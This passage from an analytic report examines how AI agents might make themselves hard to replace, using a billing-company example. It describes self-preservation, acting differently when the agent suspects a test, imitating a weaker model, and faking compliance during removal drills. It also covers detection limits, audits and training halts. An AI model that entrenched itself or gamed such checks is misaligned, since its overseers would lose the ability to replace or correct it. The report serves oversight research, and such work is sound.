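The first choice of provider also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's average share of the provider choices in four later files was 90.3 percent, even though those files did unrelated jobs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus started with Alibaba in only 4.5 percent of cases, but when it did, Alibaba's share of the choices in the later files was 77.8 percent. A sensible engineer might also stay with one provider to have a single account and bill, but the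 first choice still makes that provider harder to leave.

Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent. A model may favor its maker's products because it saw more examples of them in training. If a developer had trained the preference on purpose, the intent would be the developer's, and the developer's internal records would be better evidence of it than the agent's code.

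The pattern is less consistent when agents choose other models to help them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents pass part of a task to any of ten other models. GPT-5.5 picked another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, but it delegated only 52 times. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than expected by chance. The team ran each combination of model, task set and condition only once, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

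### Whether agents favour their own work

An agent that preferred its own code might advise the billing company to keep the existing pipeline even when a rival's was better. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested for this preference by asking models to choose the better of two short programs without saying who had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over one by DeepSeek-V3 in 75.2 percent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither program, chose Haiku's in 63.4 percent of the same pairs, so Haiku favoured its own work by 11.8 percentage points.

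The researchers then removed comments and other explanatory text, gave variables neutral names and standardised the layout. The programs worked as before, but Haiku's preference fell to −1.1 points, which is effectively zero. Haiku writes a lot of documentation, and it also favoured well-documented programs when it judged two other models' work, so it seems to have favoured its own programs for their style rather than because it had written them.

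This experiment uses the same logic as the counterfactual definition. If Haiku had chosen its programs because they were its own, removing the comments should have changed its choices only if it needed them to recognise its work. Barkhordar and Thapa's test can't fully exclude that possibility, but Haiku showed similar preferences when judging other models' programs, which makes it less likely. Most of the models they tested were small or fast versions, and the programs were only a few lines long. GPT-5, the one flagship model in the comparison, showed no preference for its own code.

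The billing company could use the same technique before asking any agent to compare two pipelines.

### What short tests can miss

*SysAdmin* gave agents ten tasks in a row, *Instrumental Choices* allowed up to half an hour of working time, and Zhang and colleagues set a limit of five minutes. An agent gains little from becoming indispensable to a system that will disappear when the session ends, so these tests provide little evidence about entrenchment through design. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last for days or weeks.

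A tester could save time by preparing the history in advance. The agent would start with two years of contracts, code and messages, then face one design decision that affects its own future. The history would have to be convincing, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their records for signs of such suspicion and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test", and then followed the rules. In 10 of the 11 cases, the agent did not take the shortcut. The search covered only text that the researchers could read, and some developers encrypt their models' reasoning, so the true number could be much higher.

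A clean result in the proposed billing experiment would be hard to interpret, because an entrenching agent that recognised the test might choose the plain design in all three conditions. If the agent wrote more custom code only when its future depended on doing so, that would be stronger evidence of entrenchment. Even then, the agent might be acting as it thought the scenario called for, so the tester would need to repeat the experiment with different stories.

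Examining a model's internal workings could help, but neither *SysAdmin* nor *Instrumental Choices* did so. Azarm and colleagues describe methods that search those workings for signs of the model's true intent, and say that how far its written reasoning can be trusted is still an open question. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues leave the search for internal signs of this behaviour to future work.

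Reruns also require access to the same model. Barkhordar and Thapa could not repeat some of their tests because the supplier withdrew Grok 4 Fast between March and September 2026. An inspector who questions a design two years after an agent wrote it may be unable to rerun the agent unless the developer has kept a copy of the model and the company has saved the instructions and files the agent worked from.

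## False alarms, and what a trigger should set in motion

A trigger set at six months of replacement time would fire at both billing companies, since switching takes nine months at each. If the trigger is meant to detect deliberate entrenchment, the alarm at the first company is false. Measuring replacement time more carefully would not prevent the false alarm.

### The smallest possible error

A test for entrenchment can make two kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless systems it flags, and its miss rate is the share of entrenching systems it passes. A standard result in statistics, Le Cam's two-point lemma, sets a minimum for their sum:

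false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' readings. For any set of possible readings, such as "more than six months", the groups may differ in how often their readings fall into it, and TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if both groups produce every reading equally often, and 1 if they have no readings in common.

The proof is short. A test fires on some set of readings. Its detection rate is how often readings from entrenching systems fall in that set, and its false-alarm rate is how often readings from harmless systems do. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove a limit on auditing procedures.

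The table below gives an invented example.

| Time needed to replace the agent | Harmless agents | Entrenching agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 40% | 10% |
| 3 to 6 months | 30% | 20% |
| 6 to 12 months | 20% | 30% |
| Over 12 months | 10% | 40% |

The largest difference is for "more than six months", which covers 70 percent of entrenching agents and 30 percent of harmless ones. The total variation distance is therefore 0.4, so the two error rates must add up to at least 60 percent. A threshold of six months reaches this minimum, with 30 percent false alarms and 30 percent misses. Raising the threshold to twelve months cuts false alarms to 10 percent but raises misses to 60 percent.

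If replacement times had the same distribution in both groups, TV would be 0 and the error rates would add up to at least 100 percent. Any rule that flagged 5 percent of harmless agents would then catch only 5 percent of entrenching ones, no better than picking agents at random. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that the same limit applies to safety tests in general, because no rule based on test results can separate two models with different aims if both would produce the same results equally often.

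The limit comes from the observation itself, so overcoming it requires a new observation rather than a better analysis of the same one. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains this with software that tries to detect essays written by AI. The software has only the finished text, whereas a teacher can ask the student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example. Similarly, an inspector who estimates the replacement time of a finished pipeline could learn more by asking the agent to hand the pipeline over.

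### Whether an entrenching agent can pass as harmless

An agent that expects reviewers to look for missing documentation can write plenty of notes. The notes might explain every rule in the billing pipeline but give the wrong reasons for the rules that matter. A reviewer who doesn't know the real reasons would approve the notes.

Schnell describes a case in which imitation was easy. On average, seven detectors wrongly labelled essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written 61.3 percent of the time. When researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6 percent.

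In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) explains an asymmetry behind such cases: an agent can fake being unable to tell two things apart, but it can't fake being able to. A capable billing agent could pretend to confuse yearly and monthly discounts, for example, while one that really confuses them will keep making mistakes. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The same reasoning suggests that obscure code is poor evidence of entrenchment. An inspector who treats it as a sign of concealment will flag honest agents that can't write clearer code, and will pass a skilled agent that writes what the inspector hopes to see.

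A working handover is harder to fake. Suppose the entrenching agent teaches a rival everything about the pipeline in order to look harmless. If the company then closes the old agent's account and the rival bills all 3,000 customers correctly, the old agent has become replaceable, even if it only meant to appear so.

This argument is strong for a complete handover but weaker for a removal drill, which covers only part of the work for a limited time. The agent could explain its work for the 300 customers in the drill and leave its work for the other 2,700 obscure, or cooperate only when it recognises a drill. Santos-Grueiro used simple additional training to make a small language model comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the signal was only implicit. The agent could also pass the drill and then spend the next year making itself hard to replace again.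 Companies can reduce these risks by choosing some customers at random, repeating the drill without notice and actually closing the agent's account during it, since code like Davis Lu's kill switch runs only when the account is closed.

Even a complete handover is weak evidence of an agent's motive. An agent that is trying to entrench itself may cooperate because it has no choice, and an honest agent may fail to hand over its work because nobody else can follow its code. So although handovers are a good remedy for lock-in, their results give little reason to halt training.

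### The arithmetic of rare cases

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. The calibration of *SysAdmin*, the experiment that put agents in charge of a server, provides a false-alarm rate. Its AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues had people review all 51, and the reviewers rejected 11. That left 40 real cases and 2,760 harmless tasks, so the judge had wrongly flagged 11 of the 2,760 harmless tasks, or about 0.4 percent.

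The number of misses is less certain. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, beginning with 51 chosen at random. They found no missed cases in the sample, and the team assumed there were none in the rest. But finding none in 51 random tasks is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with the judge having missed as many as 157 cases, which would mean it caught only about a fifth of all the power-seeking. The reviewers went on to check more tasks, which makes such a high number less likely. The false-alarm rate would be about 0.4 percent whether the judge missed no cases or 157.

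Now suppose that regulators check 100,000 systems once each and that 10 of them are truly entrenching, though nobody has measured the real rate. Suppose also that the first test catches every entrenching system, and that a hypothetical second test detects 80 percent of entrenching systems and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The second test's errors must be independent of the first's.

| | Entrenching | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
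|---|---|---|---|
| Systems checked | 10 | 99,990 | |
| Flagged by the first test | 10 | 399 | 2.4% |
| Flagged by both tests | 8 | 4 | about two thirds |

The second test removes almost all the false alarms but misses two of the ten entrenching systems. The results depend heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 systems were entrenching, 72 percent of the first test's flags would be correct even without the second test.

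A rule that halted training after a single flag would fire almost constantly. Among 1,000 harmless systems, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Requiring both tests to agree cuts this to 4 percent, but the chance rises to 98 percent again with 100,000 harmless systems.

The second test assumed above may be unrealistically accurate. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged transcripts and 17 of 49 harmless ones. If those rates held and only 1 percent of transcripts contained sabotage, 1.6 percent of flags would be correct. With auditors like these as the second test in the example above, about 5 entrenching systems and 138 harmless ones would remain flagged, so fewer than 4 percent of the flags would be correct.

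Independent tests are also hard to design, because a harmless system that fails one test is likely to fail another. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an agent. One detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7 percent of harmless runs chosen because they looked suspicious. If harmless systems that failed the first test were three times as likely as others to fail the second, 12 false alarms would remain instead of 4, and only 40 percent of flags would be right. A harmless billing agent with two years of odd exceptions in its code could easily be one of the 12.

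The base-rate calculation treats each system separately, but thousands of companies may use the same model, so investigators could also count alarms across all of them. If 10,000 companies used one model, investigators would expect about 40 false alarms from the first test. A count of 100 would be far too high to be chance and would give them reason to suspect the model, even if they couldn't tell which companies it had affected. But an honest habit could also raise the count, as when Fable wrote custom code nearly twice as often as an older model. Investigators would still have to test whether the model's choices changed when its own future was at stake.

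### What counts as false

Everything so far counts an alarm as false if the agent did not entrench itself deliberately. Some researchers would reject that definition.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system scheming to take it. It says economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, a reason that disappears if AI does the work instead. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked.

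On this view, the nine months at the first billing company are a small part of a real danger, so an alarm there would not be false. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole societies. They suggest tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They leave open how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. A regulator would have to answer both questions to set a threshold.

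Dependence alone would also be too broad a condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate decisions may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. It considers disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains. The billing company has an expensive way back, so it does not meet that standard.

Others give more weight to what the system is trying to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on power-seeking because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Motive also helps predict what an agent will do next. If the billing company announces that it will switch in a year, an honest agent will carry on as before, while an entrenching agent may use the year to make switching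 harder. A motive that came from training could also appear in the next model. For these reasons, a training halt makes more sense as a response to intent than to dependence.

But lock-in from honest work can become dangerous later. In their playbook for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned model or a plain malfunction. If a faulty update made the honest billing agent start overcharging customers, the company would find it just as hard to remove as if the agent had planned to stay.

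Stix and colleagues would avoid relying on judgements of motive. They think researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies too poorly to rely on, so they propose acting on three things outside the model:

- *Deployment context* is what people use the agent for and where. Billing is less critical than a power grid, but a failure could spread to the accounts and the bank.
- *Affordances* are the means the agent has to affect the world, such as its link to the bank. Managers should remove any that the task does not need.
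- *Permissions* are what the agent may do with those means. The billing agent might prepare payment requests but need a person to approve large ones.

A company can apply these limits without deciding whether its agent wants to stay. They reduce the damage an agent can do, but they would not stop lock-in from growing, because the billing agent can't do its job without permission to write billing code. The playbook also excludes gradual disempowerment as too uncertain.

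Whether an alarm at either of the two billing companies is false depends on what the trigger is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect intent, an alarm at the first company is false and one at the second is correct. If it is meant to detect dangerous dependence, both alarms are correct or both are false, depending on the threshold.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How many false alarms a trigger can tolerate depends on what it sets in motion. A response is worthwhile if

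p · B > C

p is the chance that a flag is right, C is the cost of the response, and B is the benefit of responding to a system that really is entrenching. The table gives the smallest B that justifies each of three responses. The drill's cost comes from the earlier billing example, and the other two are invented.

| Response | Cost | Benefit needed if 2.4% of flags are right | Benefit needed if two thirds are right |
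|---|---|---|---|
| Removal drill | $24,000 | $1 million | $36,000 |
| Restriction for one month | $60,000 | $2.5 million | $90,000 |
| Training halt for one month | $500 million | $20 billion | $750 million |

A removal drill can therefore make sense even when almost every flag is wrong, especially since staff at a harmless company also learn from it. But a training halt based on the first test alone would have to prevent about $20 billion of harm for each truly entrenching system to be worthwhile. Some people would count any delay in AI development as a benefit, but they would favour a halt whether or not an agent had entrenched itself.

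In his plan for incidents in which people lose control of AI, Gruetzemacher also weighs the damage a response would do. A drastic measure becomes justified when the incident's damage is about as great as the measure's. He sorts measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, Class 1 restricts networks or computing across a wider area, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. A company's restriction on its billing agent would be Class 0.

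Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental incidents and escalation for adversarial ones. Circuit-breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that pause a stock market when prices fall too fast. In escalation, officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

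His paper leaves open how to recognise which kind of incident is under way, a serious gap for lock-in because the same nine months could call for either method. Circuit-breakers are also poorly suited to slow dependence. Pausing a stock market gives traders time to think, but disconnecting the billing agent stops the invoices. A more useful circuit-breaker would let the agent keep sending invoices but stop it from adding custom code until the company had passed a removal drill. The replacement cost would then grow more slowly, and managers could lift the restriction in minutes if the alarm proved false.

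Han and Boyle propose that stopping should require less evidence than restarting. A supervisor could impose a narrow restriction, approved in advance for a particular risk, as soon as a warning appeared, and others would review it afterwards. Lifting the restriction would require new evidence and approval from someone independent. They also want different people to hold the rights to restrict and to restore. At the billing company, an engineer might block the agent from changing prices because of one odd log entry, and the finance director would decide when to unblock it.

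This rule is sensible for narrow restrictions because a mistake does little harm. It would be risky for a training halt, since thin evidence could start an expensive stop and the developer might never get the evidence needed to end it. If the developer had to prove that its model had no tendency to entrench itself, good behaviour in tests would not be enough, by Santos-Grueiro's argument. A halt therefore needs a restart condition that the developer can meet. For example, the rule could require that, across a stated number of tests, the model's design choices no longer change when its own future is at stake. Passing these tests would not prove that the tendency was gone, but it would be enough to end the halt.

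The responses can also test the agent. The billing company could begin with a drill, which is appropriate whether the agent is honest or entrenching itself. If the drill showed a long replacement time, managers could restrict custom code and start training a second agent. An honest agent has no reason to interfere with these steps. If the agent hid files or used a spare password, managers would have much better evidence of entrenchment than the nine months, and could revoke its access and ask the developer to rerun the model. They should first make sure the agent can verify their authority, because agents in *SysAdmin* often rejected genuine security alerts as attempts to trick them. Evidence from many companies, combined with controlled tests of the model, could then justify a training halt.

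### What a halt would leave in place

During a training halt, the billing company's replacement cost would keep rising by $3,000 a month. Over a six-month halt starting at the end of the second year, it would rise from $72,000 to $90,000.

A halt that covered every developer could even prolong the lock-in, because it would delay stronger models that could make the pipeline easier to rebuild and understand. If the halt covered only the developer of the suspect model, that developer's rivals could keep improving, which would make it easier for customers to leave.

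The strongest reason for a halt is that it would delay the next model until the developer had dealt with any tendency towards entrenchment that training had produced. A company that can't easily leave its supplier will probably accept the supplier's upgrade, and the new model would take over the old one's access, code and notes. Without a halt, a more capable model with that tendency would start from the position its predecessor had spent two years building.

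Fixing the tendency may require training, so a halt would need an exception for corrective work. Someone would then have to check that the developer was not also using the exception to make the model more capable. Counting chips and computation could show how much training was happening but not what it was for.

Organizations that are already locked in need help with the systems they have. Stopping Anthropic from training new models, for example, would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon's networks.

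### How rival states could use a vague trigger

A trigger that applied in only one country would give other countries a chance to get ahead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI influence usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to evade the limits. If some countries accept limits and others refuse, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mainly as a way to gain time.

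A vaguely worded international agreement would create a different problem. Suppose two rival states agree to halt training whenever an AI system becomes "unduly" hard to remove. If each state has 1,000 harmless systems and the first test's error rate applies, each could expect about four false alarms among the other's systems. Either could then cite a real flag to demand a halt at almost any time. It could also excuse its own locked-in systems as ordinary infrastructure, and the other state would have no agreed measurement to dispute that.

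Governments can also misuse such powers at home, as the California ruling on Anthropic's designation showed. If officials could stop a company's training because its products were too entrenched, they would have another way to retaliate against critics, since almost every successful product is hard to replace.

Too many false alarms could also discredit real ones, and Stix and colleagues worry that people would then dismiss loss of control as speculation. The problem is worse for slow changes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect a gradual loss of control until they have already given up their authority, and says that researchers still need to define gradual disempowerment clearly. A state that wanted to ignore a justified alarm could point to the lack of a clear definition.

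Gruetzemacher notes that if a dangerous system had spread abroad and become deeply entrenched, a single country could not contain it without other countries' cooperation, unless it violated their sovereignty. Countries could cooperate more easily if the trigger used a measurement that each could repeat, such as the number of months needed to restore a service in a removal drill. Observers from each country could watch drills on randomly chosen systems and apply the same limit to all of them. The countries would have to let foreign inspectors near systems they considered sensitive, and might refuse for military ones. The drills would measure only how hard the systems were to replace, so the results could justify requiring a backup supplier or restricting new uses, but not a halt that depended on proof of intent.
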